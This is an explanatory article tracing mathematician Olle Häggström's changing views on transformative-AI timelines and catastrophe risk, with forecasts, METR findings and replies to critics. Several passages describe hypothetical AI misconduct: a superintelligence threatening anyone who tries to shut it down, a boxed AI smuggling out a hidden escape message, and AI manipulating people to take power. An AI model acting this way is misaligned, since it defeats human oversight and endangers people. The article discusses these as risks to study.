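# Olle Häggström's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is, before and after GPT-4

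## Who is Olle Häggström, and what did he expect of AI before ChatGPT?

Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who made his name in probability theory and is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He writes on his blog, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that midway through his career, proving obscure theorems no longer motivated him enough, and he set out to work on the most crucial issues facing humanity instead. Two of his books discuss AI at length. *Here Be Dragons* was published in English in 2016, and *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines") in Swedish in the spring of 2021. Both came out before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

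His interest in AI predates both books. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, recalls finding the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety research, in 2008 or 2009. If any single text convinced him of the "unique importance" of AI safety, he writes, it was a paper Yudkowsky published in 2008. He does not say when he became convinced. Elsewhere he recalls that in 2016 he was still agnostic about which of several technologies would matter most. Both statements are recollections from years later, and they are easiest to reconcile if Yudkowsky's paper persuaded him gradually.

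### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend a good deal on how it is defined. Before ChatGPT, Häggström mostly wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined in 2021 as AI that has all the abilities underlying human intelligence, each at human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles a limited kind of task, such as playing board games or recognising images.

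In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a different concept, transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. AI can meet one definition without meeting the other, since a machine that fails at some things every human can do might still upend the economy. Häggström knew of Cotra's concept when he wrote his 2021 book, but treated the two as one to keep the discussion short. He explains this in *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023*, the long afterword he wrote for a new edition from his Swedish publisher, Fri Tanke, in September 2023.

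A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution rather than a single year, because two people who both name 2050 as their median may give very different odds of arrival in the next five years.

The forecasts matter because transformative AI might lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. AI alignment is the work of ensuring that advanced AI has goals compatible with human values and welfare. Large language models later changed many people's timelines, including Häggström's. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. By doing this repeatedly, it can continue a text that someone else has begun.

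### The 2016 book

In *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström (2016) argued against the belief that scientific and technological advances will save us and that we should therefore want as many of them as possible. AI was one of many dangers he discussed. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016), who reviewed the book for the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, mentions nuclear war, global warming, engineered pathogens, cheap weapons made with nanotechnology, asteroids and volcanoes. According to Bergström, Häggström's main message was that the world needs much more research on such dangers.

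He was open-minded and vague about when AI would reach human level. Bergström reports that Häggström thought machines might very well match or exceed human intelligence within this century. A second, much more hostile review, Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), quotes a similar line from the AI chapter: "there is a good chance it may happen within a century".

Häggström had several reasons for this. He thought it absurd to suppose that human intelligence is the highest the universe allows. He took from the philosopher David Chalmers the idea that people might breed human-level AI by artificial selection, much as they breed crops. He also cited surveys of experts, which then pointed towards the middle of the century. In one from 2012 and 2013, which Häggström still cited in 2021, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050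 and a 90% chance by 2075. The respondents also saw about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

He was warier of extrapolating from computer hardware. He counted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, among some "nice pieces of curve-fitting", and thought the growth might slow long before it reached any physical limit. The reviewer at Debunking Denialism accuses him of inconsistency, because later in the book Häggström treats the same trend as empirical evidence relevant to a future breakthrough. The charge seems overstated, since a trend can be evidence without being a law of nature. It is then weaker evidence, though, and a forecast that rests on it should give a correspondingly wide range.

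The same reviewer makes a better point about track records. People had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for some sixty years, so the reviewer asks why anyone should trust a new round of expert guesses. Häggström had raised this problem himself, and part of his answer was to distinguish narrow AI, which had made real progress, from AGI, which had yet to do so. That does little to settle the matter, since success at chess is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. But a record of failed predictions counts mainly against confident claims that AGI is near, and Häggström made no such claim. The argument from artificial selection is easier to criticize. Plant breeders select for a few visible traits in organisms that tolerate a lot of genetic change, and the reviewer doubts that computer code is as tolerant of changes. Even if it were, the argument would show that human-level AI is possible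 without showing that a century is enough to build it.

Häggström was firmer about what would happen if such machines did arrive. His reasoning relied on distinguishing final goals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it adopts as means. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more if it were more intelligent, so improving itself becomes an instrumental goal. Each improved version has the same reason to improve itself further, which leads to what the literature calls an intelligence explosion. The AI eventually turns the Earth and its inhabitants into paperclips, without anyone needing to have programmed it to be hostile. Häggström also accepted that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily become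 benevolent.

Häggström considered it terribly naive to count on controlling a superintelligence by pulling the plug, since it might, for instance, threaten anyone who tried. Bergström objects that a threat is worthless once the power is off, and that a prisoner can be far cleverer than his guard and still remain in prison. He allows, though, that the size of the gap in intelligence may matter, and that things might move too fast for anyone to notice the danger. Häggström's argument depends on one of those two conditions, and neither helps predict when superintelligence will arrive.

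He also conceded that most experts found an intelligence explosion wholly unrealistic. In a comment on Bergström's review, he added that most of these experts, who worked in computer science, mathematics and physics, had never thought seriously about the question. That would help explain why he cited expert surveys on the arrival of human-level AI but set aside expert opinion on what would come next, though a critic might call this selective.

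Neither reviewer reports a probability of disaster from AI, though both go through the AI chapter in detail. The absence is a little surprising, because Häggström is a statistician and argued in the same book that decision-makers need probabilities. But he was suspicious of shortcuts to such numbers. He examined the doomsday argument, which is meant to show on purely statistical grounds that the end of humanity is probably near, and concluded that it had large enough gaps to be ignored for the time being.

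Häggström also didn't need a high probability of catastrophe to take the risk seriously. He discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's thesis that losing the last one per cent of humanity would be far worse than losing the first 99 per cent, because all later generations would be lost too. On that view, even a small chance of extinction deserves a lot of attention. Bergström notes that Häggström seemed drawn to the further conclusion that we should spend nearly everything we have on reducing that chance, but then backed away because of the burden on people alive today.

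In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, the post that launched his newer blog, Häggström writes that the issue long seemed somewhat abstract to him because the transition was "most likely at least decades away". He now calls the book's AI chapter very much out of date. In 2016 he stressed that AGI could well come within a century, whereas in hindsight he stresses that he did not expect it soon. The two views are compatible, but only the first appears in the passages that the two reviewers cite.

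### Between the books, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Häggström gave several talks on AI risk and wrote three papers on the future of AI. His tone stayed cautious, and for *Should Apocalyptic AI Scenarios Be Taken Seriously?*, a talk published that June, he promised a "cool-headed and balanced evaluation" of whether the scenarios deserved any attention (Häggström, 2017).

In October he sat on a panel at the European Parliament in Brussels with the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent critic of worries about AI. STOA (2017), the Parliament's committee on science and technology options, summarised Häggström's position: the chance of serious harm might be small and was poorly understood, but the harm would be grave enough that we must take the risk seriously. This is much milder than Bergström's paraphrase of the 2016 book, in which the machines would perhaps, or probably, enslave or exterminate us,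 but the two concern different probabilities. Bergström was describing what might happen once superintelligent machines existed and were out of control. The committee was describing the overall chance of serious harm, which also depends on whether anyone builds such machines. Both are also other people's wording, so the difference is weak evidence that Häggström changed his mind.

In his essay for the proceedings, Häggström described both optimism and pessimism as "biased distortions of the evidence at hand". A person who puts the chance of a good outcome at 99% is not an optimist in this sense if the evidence supports that figure. He was ready to call only one kind of optimism rational, which was to work on the assumption that the future is still open and that our actions today may affect it.

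Häggström's technical work that year addressed what a dangerous AI could do, not when it might exist. One of the papers presented in *Three papers on AI futurology* (Häggström, 2017) considers a thought experiment by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a superintelligent AI is confined so strictly that it can only answer yes or no, and is reset after every answer. Häggström concluded that the AI might in principle still smuggle out a message that helps it escape. Whether this would work in practice was unclear, and depended on how well the AI could hide that its answers were dishonest.

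He was less patient with people who dismissed the problem. Pinker had said at the Brussels meeting that we could avoid a paperclip catastrophe by not building such stupid systems. Häggström replied in a January 2019 blog post that aligning an AI's goals with ours well enough to avoid catastrophe is difficult and full of subtle traps. He also complained that Pinker imagined researchers in the field proclaiming that we are doomed, when nearly all of them, like Häggström himself, said there were risks we needed to find ways to avoid.

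### The 2021 book

Häggström had given AI one chapter in an earlier book, and *Tänkande maskiner* was entirely about it. In it he separated questions about AGI from the dangers of technology we nearly have already. The third chapter, *Framtida AI utan AGI* ("Future AI without AGI"; Fri Tanke, 2021), covers those dangers, and its first example is autonomous weapons. He points out that an army needs 100,000 soldiers to use 100,000 rifles, but can use more killer robots without a matching increase in personnel. These problems were pressing whatever one believed about AGI.

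The fourth chapter, "Timetable for AGI", discusses when AGI might arrive. Häggström wrote that it might take a century or more, or a few decades. The 2023 Fri Tanke afterword quotes these conclusions with page numbers. He also discussed Cotra's forecast, which had a median of 2050, as the most thorough work on the question up to then.

Häggström also mentioned an internal OpenAI poll, reported by the journalist Karen Hao in 2020, in which the staff's median guess was that AGI would arrive in 15 years, around 2035. He did not adopt that figure, but he thought it would be unwise to dismiss it entirely. This seems about right for the evidence he had. OpenAI's staff see results before outsiders do, which is a reason to take their guess seriously, but people who join a company founded to build AGI are likely to be those who think it can be done soon, so the guess is probably skewed early. The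 median alone also does not show how much the staff disagreed.

Häggström's dates hardly changed between his 2016 and 2021 books. His estimate went from a good chance within a century to either a few decades or a century or more. The 2021 book did add a specific, fairly early date that he thought a sensible person should keep in mind. He has since said that his timelines began to shrink around 2019, but the book's conclusions show at most a slight trace of this. An undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Olle Häggström*, quotes him calling the timeline for AGI "very much unknown", which is consistent with both books.

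Looking back in 2023 at his 2021 book, Häggström was struck by how far he had still accepted the old idea that AI and robots would compete first for physical and manual jobs, and only much later for intellectual, artistic and social ones. Language models reversed much of that order soon after the book.

He was already thinking about those models, though. In July 2021, a few months after the book appeared, Häggström (2021) challenged a popular argument that AGI is far off in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*. The argument starts from a silly failure, such as an AI that was meant to follow the ball with a TV camera during a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead. It concludes that such a machine lacks common sense, so AGI must be a long way away.

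Häggström first replied that people tend to use "common sense" as a label for whatever humans still do better than AI. Critics will therefore be able to find failures of common sense until the day AGI exists, and we cannot use those failures to judge how far off that day is. His second reply was that an AI might not need every human ability to take power from humans. It would need enough of the ones that matter, and he suspected that the ability to build better AI was among them.

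Language was another candidate, since people exercise much of their control over the world through words. Language models had improved dramatically. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), against 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before. Its developers had stressed that they used no new methods, so the improvement came from scale alone. "Nobody knows where the ceiling is for such upscaling", Häggström wrote, and he thought it legitimate to ask whether bigger language models might be the crucial ingredient.

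To show that an AI can be competent without common sense, Häggström pointed to one that solved Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, at a superhuman level. It had apparently never learned what every human player soon does, that a box pushed into a corner stays there. Sokoban has fixed rules and a clear goal, unlike taking over the world, but Häggström claimed only that nobody had given a clear argument for why larger tasks must be different. He gave no dates, and in the same post he called timelines for AGI "highly uncertain".

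## How did his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive change?

In 2021, Häggström had written that AGI might be a few decades away or more than a century. He revisited this estimate in September 2023, in the afterword to the new edition of *Tänkande maskiner*. He was still very uncertain, but wrote that the centre of gravity of his probability distribution was now considerably earlier. He thought the breakthrough might well come in the 2020s, although it was still entirely reasonable to think that obstacles would delay it until the 2030s, the 2040s or even later.

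He did not attach a probability to any of these decades, so it is clear which way his estimate moved but not how far. "Might well" could mean 10% or 40%. In 2021, he thought it unwise to dismiss a date as early as around 2035. Two years later, he was asking readers to take seriously a breakthrough before 2030.

### What GPT-4 changed

Häggström dates the new era of AI to the release of ChatGPT, but he did not regard ChatGPT as the main technical advance. He describes it as a user interface for an existing model, GPT-3.5. Before ChatGPT, someone who wanted advice on what to pack for a mountain hike had to type the beginning of a sentence and hope that the model would complete it well, whereas now they could just ask. This brought in millions of users without making the underlying model much more capable.

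GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed to him a much bigger step. Observers believed it had about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, though OpenAI kept the number secret. It got top scores on American university admission tests and on a bar exam for lawyers. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft Research group led by the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck reported that an early version showed advanced reasoning in mathematics, programming, medicine and several other fields. Häggström thought the paper's title was fair, but acknowledged in a footnote that the group might have picked tasks that favored the model.

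In 2021, Häggström had written that nobody knew the limit for making language models bigger. When GPT-4 came out two years later, nobody had reached it. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that attempts to build human ways of thinking into AI keep losing to general methods that exploit more computing power. Häggström found Sutton's wording exaggerated but thought that recent progress largely supported the argument. He was now considerably more confident that deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers, could lead all the way to AI that carries on technological development without human involvement.

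This is probably his best reason for shortening his timeline. He had named the uncertainty in advance, and the trend has not levelled off since. That is still limited evidence, because the trend may level off later, and Häggström himself wrote that it remained to be seen how far scaling would go.

### Other people's forecasts

His next reason was that Ajeya Cotra had moved her forecast earlier. Her 2020 report spread the probability of transformative AI arriving over the rest of the century, with a small tail beyond 2100 and a median of 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to 2040. The median wait had therefore fallen by 12 years, from 30 to 18, and only two of those 12 years were due to the passage of time.

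Häggström highlights two of her reasons. Larger models had kept improving with no sign of slowing down, and her first report had neglected a feedback effect in which successful AI makes investors willing to pay for still larger projects. In a podcast in May 2023, she hinted at even shorter timelines. She said transformative AI might be a few years away or 15 years or more, depending on whether scaled-up language models would learn to break large problems into parts and solve them one by one well enough to be commercially useful.

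Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, had moved in the same direction. He had thought the breakthrough was fairly distant because computers had much less computing capacity than the human brain. The performance of recent models persuaded him that their learning algorithms were considerably more efficient than the brain's, so less computing power might be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hinted that the breakthrough might be only a few years away. Häggström also heard very short timelines more and more often from people in Californian AI circles, and it seemed to him that those closer to the centre of events expected the breakthrough sooner.

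He then warned against relying too heavily on any of this. He wrote that sensing where opinion is heading, even among experts and insiders, is not a satisfactory way to make predictions, and that one needs concrete arguments, preferably in written reports that others can scrutinize. The warning applies to much of his own case. Cotra, Hinton and the people in California were all reacting to the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately.

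### Davidson's model

Häggström thought a 2023 report by the risk analyst Tom Davidson, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, was perhaps the most important written argument since Cotra's. Davidson modelled how several feedback effects might change the pace of AI development, including the investment effect that Cotra had added. Another effect, which Häggström considered potentially more important, is that better AI can do some of the work of AI researchers, which leads sooner to still better AI that can do more of that work. Automated research is also much easier to expand, because a company can run thousands or millions of copies of a program at once, which it cannot do with human staff.

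Davidson's model combined these effects and suggested that AI progress could accelerate very dramatically. Earlier writers had reached similar conclusions about an intelligence explosion with cruder models. The acceleration continues if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next one come sooner, but it fades if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI can add to the research effort.

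Häggström thought that the loop might already have started in a small way, because language models had become good at writing code. He cited an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that programming took only a little more than half as long with AI as without it. He also suspected that OpenAI had invested early in coding partly to speed up its own research. He wrote that a rapidly accelerating spiral of self-improvement might be "more or less around the corner" (translated from the Swedish).

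The coding evidence alone could not support much of that. If programming makes up a third of a researcher's work, halving the time it takes saves only a sixth of the total, and the researcher still has to choose experiments and wait for them to finish. Häggström noted that the tools of 2023 handled only fairly small programming tasks. His claim depended much more on Davidson's model and on the tools continuing to improve.

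In a footnote he raised the further concern that groupthink might have influenced both Davidson and Cotra, who were close colleagues at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. He conceded that this concern might have some merit, but he did not think anyone should dismiss the leading thinkers in a field merely because they belong to the same small circle.

### Why he gave up AGI as the marker

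Häggström changed both his estimated dates and the event he was trying to date. He had two objections to using AGI as the marker for the decisive breakthrough. First, the line between narrow AI and AGI had blurred, since GPT-4 had too many weaknesses to count as AGI but was competent in so many areas that it would be an insult to call it narrow. Second, because AGI by definition has every human ability, the concept invites the argument from silly failures, which he had criticised in his July 2021 blog post on common sense.

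In the afterword, he proposed replacing the concept with the question of when AI will be better than humans, all things considered, at taking power. His reason was that AI would need only enough of the abilities that matter for this purpose, as he had already suggested in that post. He now singled out the ability to manipulate people through language and the ability to develop powerful AI, which an AI could use to acquire other abilities it lacks.

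As a replacement, he recommended Cotra's concept of transformative AI. It avoids both objections, but it is not quite the same as AI that can take power, because a machine could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did and still be unable to take control from anyone.

The new marker also makes his 2021 and 2023 estimates harder to compare. AI with only the abilities that matter will probably arrive sooner than AI with every ability, so some of the shift towards earlier dates could come from the change of definition, though Häggström does not say how much. The new definition probably does not explain the whole shift, because Cotra's median fell by ten years without any such change.

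He has kept to this view since. In a May 2025 talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), Häggström (2025) said that the concept of AGI had once been an important teaching tool, but that people had overused it and he shared the blame. He did not think an AI would need to be able to tie a shoelace before taking over the world.

### When did he change his mind?

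In the post announcing his newer blog, Häggström writes that his timelines shrank gradually from about 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and "finally realized the need to take seriously timelines measured in years, not decades". He wrote this after February 2025, so it needs checking against what he published during those years.

The evidence is weakest for the early part of the change. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, and in the 2023 afterword Häggström recalls how impressed he was that it could recognise the genre of any text it was given and continue in the same style. He may well have begun to wonder then. But his 2021 book shows little trace of this, and the afterword compares his 2023 views with those of "a couple of years ago", which suggests that most of the change came after the book.

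The evidence for 2022 is better. According to the afterword, he gradually came to think that year that AI development might be approaching an emergency that called for slowing it down, an idea he had rejected in 2021. He raised it publicly in a video lecture on 16 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. So his thinking was already shifting before the period when he says he was in contact with Kokotajlo.

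Häggström's view had clearly shifted by March 2023. In a blog post on 1 March, Häggström (2023) called a passage in his own Swedish book "misguided" because it advised readers to drop the idea of halting AI. He now thought the risks were too alarming for anyone to rule out regulation that would give safety research more time. On 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4, the newspaper *Ny Teknik* published an article of his under a headline warning that we cannot assume we would survive an insufficiently secured GPT-5. Neither the blog post nor the opening of the article forecasts a date, but GPT-5 was the next model in the series, so his worry about it implies that he did not think dangerous AI was certainly decades away.

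These texts are consistent with his later account, but they do not mention Kokotajlo. The afterword's discussion of timelines names Cotra, Hinton, Amodei and Davidson, but not Kokotajlo, though he may have been among the people close to OpenAI whose short timelines Häggström mentions there. Because GPT-4 came out at about the same time as Häggström and Kokotajlo's first contact, Kokotajlo's influence cannot be separated from GPT-4's using the published record. The only evidence that Kokotajlo made the difference is Häggström's own memory.

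Häggström says he learned to take short timelines seriously, which is weaker than believing them. In September 2023 he still called the 2040s a reasonable guess for when transformative AI would arrive.

### From 2024 to 2026

Häggström made his next full statement on timing in June 2024, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). He noted that as late as 2021 people's timelines had tended to run to decades, but that they were now often under ten years. People in the field had become used to calling catastrophic AI risk "long-term" to distinguish it from present-day problems such as bias. He proposed dropping the term because it was confusing to apply it to something that many leading experts thought might happen this decade.

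In the essay, Häggström also called for a change in forecasting method. Cotra had compared trends in computing with biological benchmarks, taking account of how efficiently AI uses computation relative to the human brain and how fast algorithms were likely to improve. Until recently Häggström had considered this the best approach available. By 2024 he thought forecasters should instead, or at least also, look closely at what the best AI systems can do and compare them directly with humans. He saw this change of perspective as central to the drastic shortening of timelines.

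Direct comparison uses much more evidence but relies heavily on judgement. Häggström pointed out that he was smarter than GPT-4 in some respects and less smart in others, and that it was far from obvious how to weigh these against each other. He wrote that the ability to do AI research was especially crucial, because development may become orders of magnitude faster once AI matches humans at it.

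On 6 January 2025 he responded to a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Häggström (2025) wrote that timelines are inherently very difficult to estimate, but that it would be a mistake to infer that they are long. He thought they could be very short, with transformative changes in the 2020s, as Kokotajlo, Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, were suggesting. He called it "reckless and irrational" to take for granted that they were wrong, though he did not say that they were right.

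Häggström took Altman's post to mean that recursive self-improvement was about to begin in 2025, but the passage he quoted from it does not support that reading. There, Altman says that the first AI agents may join the workforce that year and that OpenAI is beginning to aim for superintelligence. Altman gives no date for superintelligence and does not mention self-improvement.

In his Lund talk, Häggström cited firmer evidence from a March 2025 study by METR, an AI safety organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR ranked tasks by how long they take a human expert, and found that the longest tasks AI could manage had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, AI would manage tasks of about eleven hours after two years and about thirty-five hours after three. Häggström acknowledged that fitting curves like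 this is very uncertain, but thought that progress since 2024 looked even faster.

He also called *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the best detailed forecast of the coming years so far. In it, AI matches the best humans at AI development in 2027. Companies then put hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work and reach superintelligence within months. Häggström did not adopt these dates. He told the audience that nobody knows how long we have, but that they should take seriously the view that it is years rather than decades.

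That August, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) was more cautious about timing than about other parts of his argument. He thought two natural assumptions implied that machines vastly superior to us are possible, but that the question of when was "much more open to reasonable debate". He separated the question of how long it will take until the most efficient AI researchers are themselves AIs from the question of how quickly an intelligence explosion would proceed after that. He thought METR's measurements had made discussion of the first question much more empirical, but that the second was still uncertain.

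His 2026 writing is more urgent in tone, but his forecast is much the same. Early that year, Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, reported Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's conclusion that we may be "only a few short years" from AI taking over the work of the leading AI developers. He himself called AI the greatest risk for the rest of the 2020s and quite possibly for the following decade. He gave an April 2026 talk a title that he admitted was melodramatic, *The fog is thick*, the precipice may be near, and we are ill-prepared. In a May post, *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, he considered a technical obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070. He used it to illustrate one way humanity might survive, so it is little evidence of how likely he thinks such a delay is, but he had evidently not ruled it out.

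### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Three years after Häggström suggested that AI might already be starting to speed up its own development, METR tested whether this was happening at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing employee surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

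METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without that help. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

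The doubling is a rough figure. Lorica reports it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year ago.

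Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

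Even so, the assessment is good evidence for the mechanism that Häggström took from Davidson, and he was right to treat it as more than science fiction. In 2023 he could point to faster programming and a theoretical model. METR later had access to a leading company's internal data and found that AI had probably caused most of a large increase in pace.

It is less clear that an explosion will follow. A company can double its pace once and then stay there, but a runaway loop requires the pace to keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI newsletter Häggström has called invaluable, writes that things are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though the estimates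 could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

Häggström's 2023 forecast is hard to test against this evidence because it allowed for the 2020s, the 2030s, the 2040s and later. METR's findings make the early end of that range more plausible than it was when he wrote. But he was trying to date the point at which AI could take control from humans, and the speed at which one company's models are improving is only indirect evidence of when AI will reach that point.

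## How did he answer critics who said language models are not intelligent?

Häggström's shorter timeline depends on GPT-4 being a real step towards transformative AI. In 2023 several critics, most of them Swedish, denied this. If language models only imitate reasoning, their rapid improvement is poor evidence about when AI will be able to do research or take power, and he had shortened his timeline for a bad reason.

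### What the critics argued

The mathematician David Sumpter had disagreed with him the longest. In October 2013 Sumpter wrote a guest post for Häggström's blog calling the intelligence explosion and many similar ideas nonsense. Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense* that this view was very common among bright and educated people, but wrong. The two later debated each other every year at Chalmers.

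In January 2023 Häggström published another exchange with Sumpter, in which he responded to the view that nobody had presented any evidence that AGI was on its way. He argued that either AGI is attainable within 100 years, or human cognition has some "secret sauce" that keeps it out of reach for that long. This overlooks the possibility that AGI might take 150 years simply because it is hard to build, even if there is nothing mysterious about human thinking.

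A month later Sumpter joined the computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Moa Johansson in an article in the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, under a headline that warned against scaremongering about AI. On his blog, Häggström (2023) complained that they had misread him. He had written that more and more observers thought AGI was entirely possible in 10 to 20 years, and the three had presented this as his own prediction, although his probability distribution was much more spread out. He was worried about a machine whose goals had no place for humans, and had not predicted a conscious or malicious one.

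That spring, Johansson called ChatGPT impressive but "nowhere near general intelligence" in *AI*, an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal. She thought it worked well because its developers had trained it on enormous amounts of text and on data about which answers people prefer. She saw no imminent risk of extinction and thought that scaling up a neural network would not necessarily produce superintelligence. She was more concerned about fraud, fake information, political influence campaigns and the models' energy use.

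The magazine had interviewed Häggström at the end of March, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, and quotes him as saying that AGI might be 20 or 30 years away but would most likely arrive "within a decade or even next year". That is bolder than the afterword he wrote in September, which gives no most likely date. A journalist's version of a spoken answer is a less reliable guide to his views than his own text, but the quotation suggests that he sometimes argued more strongly for short timelines in conversation.

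Mathias Sundin, a technology enthusiast and former member of the Swedish parliament, was blunter than Johansson. *Tänkande maskiner* quotes his reply to Häggström in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, where he wrote that GPT-4 cannot think and is not intelligent, "not even a little" (translated from the Swedish). Sundin also opposed a pause in AI development, for reasons that do not depend on whether GPT-4 is intelligent. According to *Week 15* (2023), a summary of the week's opinion pages by the Swedish development organisation FUF, he argued that a pause could prevent breakthroughs and let China and Russia catch up.

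The most detailed case came from the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*. He tested GPT-4 on 21 simple problems, most of which he had invented so that the model could not have seen them in training. By his account, it solved none. When he asked it to pick two numbers and multiply them, it chose 1405 and 1421 and gave an answer that was 480 too low. He also told it that a woman called Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 AM and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 PM, and died at 11 PM. When he asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say.

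Another problem tested elementary logic. Arkoudas asked for an example in which everything with property P also has property Q, and some object *a* has P but lacks Q. No such example can exist. GPT-4 suggested even numbers for P, positive numbers for Q and −2 for *a*. It wrote that some even numbers are negative, which ruins the example, but then wrote that the example worked anyway. When questioned further, it wrote that there might be no solution, and then offered a "proof" that there was one.

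Arkoudas was more careful about language models in general than his paper's title suggests. He thought they built genuine abstractions and could be creative, and he limited his verdict to GPT-4. He found it implausible that a system based on a language model would ever reason as well as an average engineer, but he thought no one could rule it out in advance and that the question had to be settled by testing particular systems.

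### A test for arguments against machine intelligence

Häggström (2023) set out a general answer to such critics in April, in *Are large language models intelligent?*, and adapted it for the afterword that September. He accepts that we may judge humans and machines differently if we have a good argument for doing so. But he says we should reject any argument against the intelligence of language models that would also rule out human intelligence, because humans are intelligent by any reasonable definition.

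To show why he thinks critics apply a double standard, he asks readers to imagine that they doubt he has any intelligence and test him with a riddle. Michael is at a famous museum in France, looking at its most famous painting. The artist reminds him of his favourite cartoon character from childhood. Which country does the object that character usually holds come from?

Häggström argues that anyone who would credit him with some intelligence for an answer should do the same for a language model that gives it. In his example, he imagines giving an answer that starts with the most famous painting in the Louvre, the *Mona Lisa*. Leonardo da Vinci painted it, and one of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles is also called Leonardo. That turtle carries a katana, a sword from Japan, so the answer is Japan. Most people would accept this as reasoning, if not as a sign of genius. Häggström took the answer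 from PaLM, a Google language model that researchers tested in 2022.

The riddle mentions neither the artist's name nor the sword, so PaLM had to supply several missing facts and put them in the right order. It could have learned each fact from its training text, but is unlikely to have found this odd chain of facts there. Häggström acknowledges a small flaw in the answer, which gave the turtle the surname da Vinci. A reader of the blog post found a more serious weakness. The reader could not get GPT-4 to reach the correct answer using only false facts and bad reasoning, even after revealing the answer.

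### Silly mistakes

Häggström lists seven common arguments against intelligence in language models and applies his test to each. One is that the models cannot be intelligent because they give silly answers. But everyone old enough to talk has said something silly, so taken literally, the argument would mean that no human can reason.

Arkoudas had anticipated this reply. He distinguished slips that people make when tired or careless, and soon correct, from errors that show they lack a basic concept. He thought a person who repeatedly made GPT-4's mistakes would lack concepts such as logical entailment, and he would suspect that the person's better answers came from memorisation or cheating.

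In the afterword, Häggström objects that Arkoudas seems to have picked problems that are trivial for humans but that GPT-4 fails. He argues that a being with GPT-4's abilities could test us on problems that it can solve and humans can't, and conclude that humans cannot reason.

This is a good objection to using the 21 problems as an overall measure of intelligence. It is weaker against what Arkoudas wrote about logic, because knowing what follows from what is more central to reasoning than remembering thousands of facts. GPT-4's failure to hold on to a simple implication does suggest that its grasp of logic was unreliable, but a system that reasons unreliably can still reason. Arkoudas claimed that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", so he has to explain all its successes without reasoning, whereas Häggström needs only some successes that memorisation cannot explain.

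### Only predicting the next word

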